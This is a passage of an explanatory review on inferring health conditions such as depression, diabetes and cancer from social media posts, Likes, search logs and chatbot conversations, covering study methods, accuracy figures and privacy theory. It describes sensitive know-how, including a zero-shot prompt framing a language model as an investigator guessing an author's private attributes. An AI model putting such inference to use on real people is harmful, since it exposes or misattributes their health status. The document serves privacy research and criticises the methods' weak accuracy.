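# Inferring health conditions from ordinary text: what research on digital footprints implies for privacy evaluations of language models

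## What does it mean to infer a health condition from ordinary text?

Health inference means drawing a conclusion about a person's health from text that does not state it. The text may be a forum post, a run of status updates, an email or a conversation with a chatbot. It is one kind of attribute inference, which means working out any private fact about an author, such as age, location or income, from their writing.

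Researchers first made such inferences from digital footprints, the records people leave online, such as posts, Likes, searches and purchases. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers to predict traits that included sexual orientation, political views and use of addictive substances. More recent work uses large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can attempt similar guesses without being trained for the task. How far the older findings apply to these models depends a good deal on what the text contained.

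### From a named diagnosis to a weak sign

Suppose a woman writes on a public forum, "My doctor diagnosed me with depression in March." She has disclosed her condition, so nobody has to infer it.

She might mention a drug or a clinic instead: "The pharmacy was out of my sertraline again." Sertraline is an antidepressant, so a reader with a little medical knowledge could reasonably suspect depression. But doctors also prescribe it for panic disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, so that inference could be wrong.

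Or she might describe symptoms: "I wake at four most nights and I haven't wanted to see anyone since Christmas." Readers learn about her sleep and mood, but they still have to guess the condition, because a grieving person could write the same sentence.

Finally, she might write something like "I left my umbrella at my sister's, so I had to go back, and I got soaked." A human reader would conclude nothing from this, but people with more depressive symptoms do, on average, use "I", "me" and similar words slightly more often. *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019) pooled data on 4,754 people from six labs and found a correlation of 0.10, which means that pronoun use accounts for about 1% of the variation in depression scores. Most of that link seems to reflect a general tendency to negative emotion rather than depression in particular. It also may not hold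 in other languages. *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* (Albayrak, Aslan Genç and colleagues, 2026) studied 445 patients of Turkish psychiatric clinics. It counted the Turkish verb endings that mean "I" and found no relation to symptom severity, although negative-emotion words did track symptoms in the same texts. A sign this weak is useful only when a model combines it with hundreds of others.

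Everything except the named diagnosis counts as health inference here. The drug name is debatable, since anyone can look up what the drug treats. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It is a benchmark, or standard test, of whether an AI assistant's messages give away private facts about its user. It treats the words "diabetic" and "T1D" as direct disclosures, and a mention of carrying insulin and a glucose monitor as a clue.

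Most studies do not distinguish these cases, partly because of how they find people with a condition. A common method is to search for posts such as "I was diagnosed with depression" and treat the people who wrote them as patients. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both uses and criticises this method. Such a post is not a verified diagnosis, and unless researchers remove it, the text that a model later reads will contain an explicit disclosure. Ma and colleagues removed the disclosures of 739 Reddit users across eight conditions and examined the surrounding posts. For six of the eight conditions, the language of distress in the year before the disclosure was strongest in the final month. Deleting the disclosure therefore still leaves much language of distress, written by someone who is about to announce a diagnosis.

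Other studies mix the cases by analysing everything a person wrote. Merchant, Asch and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, used whole Facebook timelines and deliberately did not separate health-related posts from the rest. The word clusters that marked depression included "stomach, head, hurt", which are symptoms. Alcohol abuse was associated with "drink, drunk, bottle", which describes the behaviour itself, and diabetes with "god, family, pray", which is a very weak sign. Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, likewise report sadness and loneliness alongside increased self-reference. In both studies, a single accuracy figure covers all these kinds of language.

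Mixing stated and implied facts matters because the stated ones are easier to score. In *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 short essays by 955 people. They asked it to estimate each writer's answers to the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, and to note which symptoms the essay mentioned outright. The correlation with the writers' own answers was on average 0.18 higher for symptoms that GPT-4 marked as explicit than for those it had to infer. For suicidal thoughts the difference was at least 0.25. The gap is probably wider in ordinary posts, because these writers were answering a direct question about whether they had been depressed, so even the "implicit" symptoms were inferred from text about the illness.

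### Training a model and asking one

A footprint model is a statistical model that learns from many people whose footprints and traits are both known, and predicts the trait in others. Merchant and colleagues, for example, recruited patients of an urban hospital system who agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records, and kept the 999 who had written at least 500 words. The medical records served as ground truth, the standard for scoring predictions. Software turned each person's writing into 700 numbers: 200 for topics, meaning clusters of words that tend to occur together, and 500 for the single words and word pairs most closely tied to the diagnoses. For each of 21 groups of conditions, a learning algorithm searched for patterns linking those numbers to the medical records.

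To test the result, the researchers split the patients into ten groups, trained the model on nine and predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every group. The model was therefore never tested on a person it had been trained on. They also built a baseline model from age, sex and race alone. The text-based model needs to outperform this baseline because language reveals a person's age and sex, which predict many illnesses on their own. For pregnancy, where sex is an obvious predictor, the researchers compared only women.

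A language model makes most of this unnecessary. The user writes an instruction and pastes in the text, which is called zero-shot use because the user supplies no training examples. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a typical instruction. The instruction describes the model as an expert investigator, presents one author's Reddit comments as a guessing game, and asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by the three best guesses. To infer a different attribute, the user changes a word or two, whereas a footprint model would need a new set of labelled patients.

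The two methods can perform about equally well. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) tested both on transcripts of primary care visits. On a measure where 1 is perfect, an openly available language model with no special training scored 0.510 and a model trained on word counts scored 0.500. Conversations between patients and doctors are hardly ordinary text, so this is weak evidence about forum posts. Even when the scores match, the methods differ in whether the user can tell how often they err. Training a footprint model requires ground truth, which can also be used to measure its error rate, but someone can ask a language model without that data and get an answer with no error rate.

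### Reading an accuracy figure

Most models score each person, and someone then chooses a cut-off above which to flag people. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 people, 100 of whom have depression.

| | Has depression | Does not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population with the condition, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags (70 of 100, or 70%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag (720 of 900, or 80%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition (70 of 250, or 28%). This last number matters most to someone who has been flagged, and it falls further as the condition gets rarer. Accuracy, the share of all people classified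 correctly, is a poor guide because this model scores 79%, while a model that flagged no one would score 90%.

Moving the cut-off trades sensitivity against specificity, so researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on the cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the condition than to a random person without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect model yields 1. Researchers have no agreed threshold for a good AUC. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* cites 0.70 as the threshold for "sufficient" discrimination. Merchant and colleagues call 0.65 strong, partly because body-mass index, a standard risk factor, predicted diabetes in their own sample with an AUC of only 0.64.

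Language models often return a ranked list of guesses instead of a score, and researchers may count a success if any of the top three is right. This can greatly overstate the model's accuracy. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* that one of their attributes, a distress scale, had only three levels, so three different guesses were bound to include the correct one.

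### Inference and memorisation

A language model can also reveal someone's health without inferring anything, by repeating passages of text it stored during training, which researchers call memorisation. The risk is clearest for models trained on medical records. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on 378,000 clinical notes. They measured both the patient-specific text the model repeated word for word and the sensitive diagnoses it revealed. They also warn against overcounting, since 36% of the memorised text was template wording common in clinical notes.

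A model's answer about a person is inferred rather than memorized if the model could have given the same answer about someone who never appeared in its training data. The two problems need different remedies. Deleting a patient's notes before training prevents the model from reciting them, but the model could still infer the illness from that patient's forum posts a year later. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes the model as a data store when it recites and an inference engine when it infers.

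The term "attribute inference attack" is easy to misread because it has two meanings. In older machine-learning research, it usually means recovering a missing field from a record in the training set, and Mireshghallah and Li list that attack under leakage of training data. In research on inferring health conditions from text, it means working out a person's attributes from new text.

### When an inference violates privacy, and who might make one

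Most of this research relies on contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On her view, information is subject to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, and a flow of information that breaks those norms violates privacy. Mireshghallah and Li list five things that define a flow: who sends the information, whom it concerns, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it passes. A patient who tells a doctor about depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist. If the same fact reaches the patient's employer, the change of recipient alone makes the flow a privacy violation.

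Inference fits this scheme awkwardly because nobody sent the health information. The recipient worked it out from a message that may have been entirely proper. Huang and colleagues count any such inference as a violation, whether the message stated the fact or implied it, because the recipient cannot unlearn it. In one of their examples, an AI assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, which lets the travel coordinator, a work contact, guess the condition. People who post in public may accept that readers will draw the conclusions a human would draw, but it is harder to believe that they accept the one drawn from the umbrella sentence. The 180 people wrongly flagged in the table raise a different problem. No true fact about their health has been revealed, but an employer who acts on the flag still harms them.

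Because the recipient matters so much, it also matters who makes the inference. A platform such as Facebook holds years of posts from millions of users, which it can use to build a footprint model, and it can act on what it finds. An employer or insurer usually holds less text but has a financial stake in the answer. Merchant and colleagues mention that trials of pricing car insurance from social media profiles were already under way by 2019.

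A stranger has only what is public, but that can be a lot. Ma and colleagues used a commercial search tool and Reddit's official interface to collect the posting histories of 83,140 Reddit users, more than six million posts. A stranger used to lack a model trained to infer health conditions from such text, but can now use a language model instead.

A chatbot is unusual because its users write to it directly, often about their troubles. It can infer a health condition during a conversation, and its operator may keep the transcript. If it also has a memory and sends messages on the user's behalf, as in the hotel example, it can pass the clues on to someone else.

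## How well did models built on digital footprints predict health?

Models built on digital footprints usually distinguished people with a health condition from people without it only moderately well. When researchers checked predictions from Facebook posts against medical records, the main AUCs ranged from 0.58 for psychoses to 0.79 for pregnancy. Most higher figures come from studies that had no medical records or from studies of people who had typed their symptoms into a search engine.

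### Likes and substance use

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, a 2013 study of Facebook Likes, had little to do with illness. The traits it covered that were closest to health were drinking, smoking and drug use, which volunteers reported in online surveys.

The researchers began with a table that had a row for each of 58,466 American volunteers and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held 1 if the person had Liked the item and 0 otherwise. The average person had only 170 Likes, so nearly every cell was 0. The researchers shrank the table using singular-value decomposition, a method that replaces thousands of columns with a few that keep as much of the pattern as possible. Each new column, called a component, is a weighted mix of Likes that tend to occur together. The researchers then entered each person's 100 components into a regression,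 which estimated how much weight to give each component when predicting a given trait. For drug use they kept only 30 components, because just 856 people had answered that question.

The AUCs for substance use fell between 0.65 and 0.73, as did the AUC for relationship status. The same method distinguished African American users from white users with an AUC of 0.95, and men from women with an AUC of 0.93. It did much worse at predicting satisfaction with life, with a correlation of only 0.17 between predicted and actual scores. The researchers suggest this is because questionnaire answers shift with a person's mood, whereas Likes build up over a longer period.

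Accuracy also depended on how many things a person had Liked. The researchers took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each and predicted their sex, age and one personality trait from random subsets of those Likes. Even one Like gave a better prediction than guessing, and each further Like added less than the one before. The test didn't cover drinking or drug use, so the study doesn't show how many Likes it takes to predict them.

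Fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers labelled as gay had Liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular but only moderately informative Likes, such as Britney Spears. This is good evidence that the model was inferring sexual orientation rather than detecting a disclosure. The researchers give no such figure for substance use, where Liking a beer brand might come close to a disclosure.

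### From words to a prediction

Later studies used the words people wrote instead of their Likes, and checked the predictions against medical records instead of surveys. Merchant and colleagues describe the method in the most detail.

For each patient, software first calculates what share of their writing each word and word pair makes up. Someone who writes "hurt" four times in 1,000 words scores 0.004 for that word.

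Next, an algorithm called latent Dirichlet allocation sorts words into topics by looking at which words tend to appear together. Nobody tells it which topics to look for, so it also picks up slang and misspellings. A word can belong partly to several topics. A person's score for a topic is a sum over all the words in it:

p(topic | person) = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | person)

Suppose "hurt" has a weight of 0.5 in a topic about pain and "head" has a weight of 0.25. If "hurt" makes up 0.4% of a patient's words and "head" makes up 0.6%, those two words add 0.5 × 0.004 + 0.25 × 0.006 = 0.0035 to the patient's score on that topic. (These numbers are invented.) Topics help because two patients who use different words, such as "stomach" and "head", can both score highly on the same topic.

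The researchers started with the 20,000 most frequent words and word pairs, but had only 999 patients. With so many words, a model will find some that fit those patients by chance but predict nothing about anyone else, which is called overfitting. To limit this, they kept only 500 words and pairs alongside the 200 topics.

Merchant and colleagues fed these 700 numbers into a classifier, the part of the system that makes the prediction. For each condition, the classifier combined the results of 1,000 decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a topic score is above a certain level. Logistic regression is a simpler alternative that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

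Finally, the researchers tested the classifier with the ten-part cross-validation described earlier. Each time, they chose the 500 words again using only the nine training groups. If they had chosen the words once from all 999 patients, information about the test patients would have leaked into the model and made the AUC too high.

### Depression before the diagnosis

A model given posts written after a diagnosis may simply detect the patient's mentions of it. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* addresses this by using only posts from before the diagnosis.

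The researchers approached 11,224 patients in the emergency department of one urban hospital. 2,903 agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records, and 1,175 of those were able to log in to Facebook. The records of 176 contained a code for depression. The researchers discarded everything these patients wrote after the code first appeared, which left 114 with at least 500 words. For each of the 114, they randomly picked five patients without the code and cut off their posts at the same date. About one in six of the final sample of 683 had depression, roughly the rate the researchers assumed for the wider population.

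The model reached an AUC of 0.69 using words and topics, compared with 0.57 using demographics, 0.59 using the length and frequency of posts, and 0.54 using posting times. Adding any of these to the words and topics hardly changed the model's accuracy, so nearly all the useful information was in the words.

The researchers also tested how early the signal appeared, using 307 patients, 56 of them with depression, who had posted in each of seven six-month periods. Posts from the last six months before the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72. Posts from a period that ended three months before the diagnosis gave 0.62, and at longer distances the model could not reliably beat chance. The 0.72 comes from a smaller group of patients than the 0.69 for full histories, so it does not prove that six months of posts work better than a full history.

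These figures measure how well the model predicted the first appearance of a depression code in one hospital system's records, not the onset of depression. A patient might already have been depressed for years or been treated elsewhere, and staff could enter the code simply because a patient mentioned a history of depression. Some of the 114 patients were probably already depressed when they wrote the posts.

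The same weakness affects the paper's most striking result, that the model was about as accurate as a screening questionnaire. The questionnaire figures come from a separate study that compared the answers of 1,551 older adults with insurance billing codes. Many people with depression never get a code, so a questionnaire that correctly identifies them is scored as wrong. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that posts and questionnaires agree about equally well with medical records, but not that posts measure depression as well as a questionnaire does.

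Some of the words that predicted depression were ones a psychologist would expect, including words of sadness, loneliness, self-reference and hostility, such as "hate". But the topic most strongly linked to depression was "hospital, pain, surgery". The researchers point out that people with depression visit emergency departments more often than others, so this topic may reflect time spent in hospitals more than a state of mind.

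None of these signs is strong alone. *Head versus heart* (Liu, Ungar and colleagues, 2022) compared the Facebook posts of 2,986 Americans with their PHQ-9 scores. Among the word categories linked to both depression and loneliness, the strongest correlation with depression was about 0.16. The signs were not specific to depression either, since 27 of the 31 categories linked to loneliness were also linked to depression. A model trained on such words may partly be detecting general unhappiness.

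Earlier work on Twitter produced similar scores. In 2013 De Choudhury, Gamon, Counts and Horvitz predicted depression from tweets, with a screening survey as ground truth. Their F1 score, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity, was 0.68. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* reports an F1 of 0.66 for the Facebook model on a sample balanced so that half the people had depression. Flagging everyone in that sample would give an F1 of 0.67, so the Facebook model's AUC of 0.68 on the same sample is better evidence that it could tell the two groups apart.

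### Twenty-one groups of conditions

Merchant and colleagues asked whether posts could also predict physical illness. Their result for depression is not an independent check on the earlier one, because both teams recruited patients from the same hospital system and built their topics from the same 949,530 status updates, about 20 million words.

A third model combined the language model with the demographic baseline. Language alone predicted all 21 groups of conditions better than chance, and the combined model beat the demographic baseline for 18. But language alone clearly beat the baseline for only 10. For the other 11, years of a patient's posts were not clearly more predictive than the patient's age, sex and race.

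The researchers single out five conditions for which posts improved most on the baseline:

| Condition | Patients with the condition | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pregnancy (women only) | 323 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 49 | 0.74 |
| Anxiety | 122 | 0.66 |
| Depression | 149 | 0.64 |
| Psychoses | 73 | 0.58 |

The paper describes Facebook language as particularly effective at predicting diabetes and the mental health conditions, including psychoses. For psychoses, that is true only relative to the baseline. An AUC of 0.58 is close to guessing, and it is a large gain only because age, sex and race barely predicted psychoses. The diabetes figure looks much better, but it is imprecise because it is based on only 49 patients.

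These models also had an advantage over the depression model because Merchant and colleagues used each patient's whole timeline, including posts written after the diagnosis. Prediction is easy when a patient posts a due date or complains about insulin. Pregnancy is the condition people are most likely to announce on Facebook, so disclosure probably explains much of its AUC.

Despite this advantage, the score for depression was 0.64, below the 0.69 from earlier posts alone. The two studies used different classifiers and selected patients differently, which could explain the gap. It may also have arisen because Merchant and colleagues gave old and recent posts equal weight. If signs of depression are strongest near the diagnosis, years of other posts would dilute them.

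### The weeks before a hospital visit

When a study compares different people, its model may pick up lasting differences between them, such as age or neighbourhood, instead of illness. *Variability in Language used on Social Media prior to Hospital Visits* (Guntuku, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by comparing each patient with themselves.

One study included 419 patients who had visited the emergency department and 167 who had been admitted to the hospital. It measured how each patient's language changed between two 30-day periods, 15 days apart, before the visit, and did the same before a random date. A model then classified which of the two changes came before a hospital visit, with an AUC of 0.64 for emergency visits and 0.70 for admissions.

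Before both kinds of visit, patients' language became more anxious and depressed, and they used less slang. Before emergency visits they also used "I" and "me" less, whereas people with depression usually use these words more. So frequent use of a word can raise a model's estimate of one health outcome and lower its estimate of another.

Some patients' posts suggested that they expected the visit. The topic that increased most before an admission contained "doctors, office, waiting, appointment". One patient complained of having to go without food before surgery the next day, and another wrote of being ready to go to the emergency room. The researchers removed posts from the day of the visit but kept posts like these. Many admissions were also related to pregnancy, where the patient knows roughly when she will go to hospital. The AUC of 0.70 therefore includes an unknown number of cases in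 which the patient had already posted about the coming visit.

### Search histories and cancer

Models built on search logs, a different kind of footprint, reached much higher AUCs. White and Horvitz (2016), in *Evaluation of the Feasibility of Screening Patients for Early Signs*, used anonymous logs from Bing. They started with 4.8 million people who had searched for symptoms related to lung cancer, such as a cough or chest pain, and found 5,443 who later typed something like "I was just diagnosed with lung cancer".

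The model was designed to predict who would type such a query. It used the symptoms people had searched for and risk factors including age, sex and the area's number of older houses, which may lack protection against radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. With data up to one week before the query, the AUC was 0.95. Among people with a full year of search history, the AUC fell from 0.94 at one week before the query to 0.87 at one year before.

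Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016), in *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma using Signals from Web Search Logs*, did the same for the most common form of pancreatic cancer. The AUC was 0.90 one week before the query and, in a smaller group with longer histories, 0.83 at 21 weeks. The researchers also tried a very strict cut-off because a false alarm about cancer does harm. At that setting, the model flagged 52 of the 1,072 people who later reported a diagnosis and wrongly flagged 30 of about three million others.

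Neither study had medical records, so nobody knows how many of these people had cancer. Paparrizos and colleagues found some evidence that many did. More than 40% of them searched for treatments in the weeks after the query, while only 0.5% of the comparison group ever did. The comparison group is a bigger problem, because most people who look up a cough or back pain have nothing seriously wrong and may search only once. It is easier to distinguish cancer patients from them than from people with another illness.

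Barcroft, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) made this criticism in *Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy* and ran a harder test. They analysed the Google histories of 235 women whose doctors had referred them to a London hospital with suspected cancer. All the women had worrying symptoms, but hospital examinations later showed that 61 had cancer and the rest had benign conditions. Among the 153 women who had searched for health topics, the best AUC was 0.82, from searches made up to 60 days before the referral.

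This is probably the most informative result on search histories, because the diagnosis was confirmed and the comparison group was realistic. The figure of 0.82 is still somewhat inflated, because it was the highest result from the many time periods the researchers tried, and they had adjusted it upwards to make up for the small number of women.

Few studies in this area confirm their participants' diagnoses. Downing, Tramontozzi and colleagues (2025) screened 2,499 articles for *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* and kept the 40 that met their criteria. They rejected 1,361 because the studies' researchers had not confirmed the diagnosis with the patient or an independent record. Of the 40, 16 concerned mental and behavioural health, 13 cancer, and only two heart and circulatory disease.

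Search histories also differ from ordinary text. People who search for "yellow skin" and "sudden weight loss" are describing their symptoms, often in more detail than they would give a friend. High accuracy on such queries is therefore weak evidence of what a model could infer from a post about a family holiday.

### Why pooled figures for depression run higher

Several meta-analyses of depression studies have found average results well above those of the hospital studies. *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning* (Phiri, Makowa and colleagues, 2025) converted the results of 36 studies into correlations and found an average correlation of 0.63 between predictions and depression. This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.87, assuming equally sized groups and normally distributed scores.

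Much of the difference in accuracy seems to come from how the studies determined who was depressed. The average correlation was 0.47 (an AUC of about 0.77) in the 16 studies that used a recognised questionnaire or diagnostic standard, and 0.72 (an AUC of about 0.93) in the other 20. Those 20 either relied on users' public statements of a diagnosis, which can leave disclosures of it in the text given to the model, or did not explain how they had identified depressed users.

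Comparing types of platform shows the same pattern. Studies of public platforms such as Twitter averaged 0.67, while five studies of more private ones such as Facebook averaged 0.37. The lower figure corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, close to the hospital study's result. Researchers studying public platforms more often rely on self-declared diagnoses, so both comparisons probably reflect the same problem. Results also varied so widely across the 36 studies that no single average describes them well.

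Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, left out studies based only on social media, partly because many have circular labels. In some, people read the posts and judge who sounds depressed, and the model then predicts those judgements from the same posts. The studies they included used interviews, written answers and chat messages, and the average AUC was 0.79. Accuracy was 75% for answers to open-ended questions and highest, at 84%, for structured clinical interviews. These interviews often ask about symptoms, so the AUC for everyday posts is probably lower than 0.79.

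Better methods may raise accuracy too. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) included only studies that used a clinical diagnosis or the PHQ-9. Models built on traditional features such as word counts averaged a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.74 for models built on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or passage, learned from the contexts in which words appear. The word counts for "I'm not sad" and "I'm sad, not angry" are nearly the same, but modern embeddings can capture the difference.

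The hospital studies used word counts and topics, so they may understate what a newer model could infer from the same posts. It is hard to say by how much, because Zhang and colleagues had only 15 models from 11 studies, and their texts included clinical interviews and writing tasks. All three meta-analyses also took the best-performing model where a study reported several, which raises their averages.

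### Which conditions were predictable?

The evidence is strongest for depression. Facebook posts predicted a recorded diagnosis with an AUC of about 0.64 to 0.72, and studies with reliable ground truth suggest that other texts or newer methods can do somewhat better. Anxiety seems about as predictable, but only one study supports this. Likes predicted substance use about as well, but the substance use was self-reported. Posts barely predicted psychoses.

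The physical conditions are harder to rank. Pregnancy had the highest AUC of any condition predicted from posts, but it is also the condition for which disclosure is the most likely explanation. The diabetes result is more interesting because the religious language associated with the condition contains no reference to the illness and remained predictive after the researchers accounted for age, sex and race. That result needs confirmation in a larger group. For cancer, the evidence comes from searches about symptoms, not ordinary writing.

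All the Facebook results based on medical records come from one hospital system in Philadelphia, where most of the participants were young Black women, so the same words may not predict the same conditions elsewhere.

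## Do those predictions hold for new groups, and what do they say about one person?

Models built on digital footprints are usually less accurate when researchers test them on a different group of people, another platform or a later period, and some fail completely. Even a model that keeps its accuracy reveals little about any one person. Models using Facebook posts predicted depression with an AUC of 0.69, and at that level most of the people a model flags would probably not be depressed. An insurer or advertiser could still profit from such a model, because it only needs to do better than chance.

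### Race and the language of depression

For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues recruited 868 Americans who completed the PHQ-9 and shared their Facebook updates. Half were Black and half were White, and the two groups were similar in age and in the balance of men and women. The researchers trained one model on each group's posts, then tested both models on people from each group whom they had left out of the training. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported depression scores.

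| Model trained on posts by | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in depression scores, and one of 0.13 for less than 2%. The bottom row is surprising because training on Black users' posts didn't fix the problem, which suggests that the first model didn't fail only because it had never seen their writing. Embeddings didn't help either, with correlations of 0.10 and 0.06 for Black participants.

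Use of "I" rose with depression among White participants but not among Black participants, who used the word more overall. Topics about self-criticism, worthlessness and not belonging showed the same split. Rai and colleagues cite an earlier finding, from Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze's *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021), that first-person pronouns were unrelated to depression in people of colour.

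Nobody knows why the difference exists. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it shows in words or tones of voice they didn't measure. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replies that the result may be due to the use of Facebook posts. Facebook is very public, many people still consider it taboo to disclose a mental illness, and Black users who also face prejudice have more reason to talk about depression only in private. If that is right, a model might detect their depression better from private messages.

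The hospital studies give some reason to think that depression does leave traces in Black users' posts, because most of the patients were Black and the models worked moderately well. But those models predicted a recorded diagnosis instead of a questionnaire score, and may have relied on different signs, such as mentions of hospitals.

### Proxy labels and topic shortcuts

Many researchers can't get medical records, so they train models on a proxy label, some online behaviour that stands in for a diagnosis. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested how well this works for schizophrenia. They trained three models on Twitter users, using a different proxy label for each, and a fourth on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed. They tested all four on 20 patients and nine healthy people, none of whom were in the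 training data.

| Label in the training data | People with the label | AUC on similar people | AUC on patients and healthy people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed a schizophrenia support organisation | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Announced a diagnosis | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Announced a diagnosis that psychiatrists judged genuine | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Received a diagnosis from clinicians | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

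The model with the best score on its own data did worst on patients. Its AUC of 0.20 means it usually gave a healthy person a higher score than a patient.

The model's word weights help to explain this. Its strongest signs of schizophrenia included "mental health", "help" and "thanks", but people who follow a support organisation include carers, professionals and charities as well as patients. Swearing counted towards a healthy classification, so the model missed a patient who swore a lot. It also flagged a healthy participant who had joked about being mentally ill for using a phone in day mode. The researchers had removed anyone who mentioned schizophrenia from the comparison group, which probably made talk of mental health even more useful for telling the two groups apart.

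A small sample and a change of platform weaken this evidence. The test included only 29 people, so each AUC could easily be off by about 0.2. The proxy models were trained on Twitter, while 99% of the posts in the clinical data came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues argue that the language on the two platforms was equivalent, citing scores for similarity in meaning of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy participants. But a similar measure gave 0.91 for the followers and the patients, and the model trained on followers still failed, so a high similarity score doesn't show that a model will transfer.

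A study of Twitter users avoids both problems by labelling the same people in two ways. Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, asked 1,006 users to complete mental health questionnaires and share a year of tweets. A model reached an AUC of 0.83 when the researchers counted people as depressed if their tweets contained certain keywords, but 0.57 when they used the questionnaire. Only half of the people with the keywords scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for depression, so the first model had mostly learned to recognise people who talk about depression.

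Models can also learn shortcuts when the labels are sound. One popular dataset contains research interviews in which a virtual interviewer asks scripted questions, along with participants' depression scores from a standard questionnaire. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Burdisso and colleagues, which found that many models get their accuracy on these interviews from the interviewer's prompts rather than the participants' answers. This matters for the wider literature because 73 of the 129 results that Fisher and colleagues reviewed used these interviews or a dataset derived from them.

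### Other platforms and later years

Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained depression-detection models on data from one social media platform and tested them on data from others, and accuracy fell substantially. They also found several confounding factors that can lead researchers to overestimate how well a model works. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection* (2022) lists the possible causes of the drop that Harrigian and colleagues investigated, including small samples, changes in language over time, delays between training a model and using it, and differences between people who disclose a diagnosis and people who don't.

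*What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety* (2019) shows how much accuracy a model can lose on a new platform when surveys provide the ground truth on both. A model trained on Facebook posts predicted depression scores with a correlation of 0.32 on Facebook but only 0.12 on Twitter. The researchers attribute the drop to differences in vocabulary and subject matter. The Twitter correlation was still clearly above zero, so some of what the model learned carried over.

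Newer models have the same weakness. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to sort posts into depression, anxiety, stress and normal. The AUC was about 0.98 on other posts from the same collection. It fell to about 0.60 on Twitter for all four models, and to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit for the three that had a fair test there.

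These figures exaggerate the effect of changing platforms, because the meaning of the labels changed too. The Reddit and Twitter posts had labels for emotions, and the researchers counted sadness as depression and anger as stress. A model that correctly distinguished a sad comment from clinical depression would have scored lower. The new posts were also much shorter, averaging 14 words on Reddit and 19 on Twitter, compared with 118 in the original collection.

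More worryingly, the models' stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by at least 50 percentage points on Twitter, compared with an average of about six points on familiar posts. Someone who used these models on a new platform would therefore get wrong answers with no warning. Further training on a few hundred labelled posts from the new platform raised the AUC by an average of 0.22, although part of that gain may come from learning the new labels.

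*Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) describes a model that its researchers trained only on sentences describing symptoms of depression. The model did very well on similar sentences, with an F1 score of about 0.9. On ordinary tweets, however, it labeled sports banter as symptoms with high confidence, because its training data had no examples of text without symptoms.

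Predictions can become unreliable over time, even on the same platform. Researchers often apply a single announced diagnosis to years of a person's posts, a practice that *Then and Now* (2022) questions. Someone who was depressed in 2014 may have been well in 2017, but the dataset would label the posts from both years as depressed. Words can also change meaning. *The Problem of Semantic Shift* (2022) describes a model that estimated a rise of more than 50% in depression on Reddit after the COVID-19 pandemic began, while other analyses disagreed. In 2020, a word like "isolation" often referred to a public health rule rather than loneliness, so a model trained on older posts could easily misread it.

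### Depression or general distress?

Kelley and colleagues also asked whether a model trained to predict depression detects depression specifically. They trained it on 70% of their participants and compared its predictions for the rest with those people's scores on nine questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | Correlation with the depression model's predictions |
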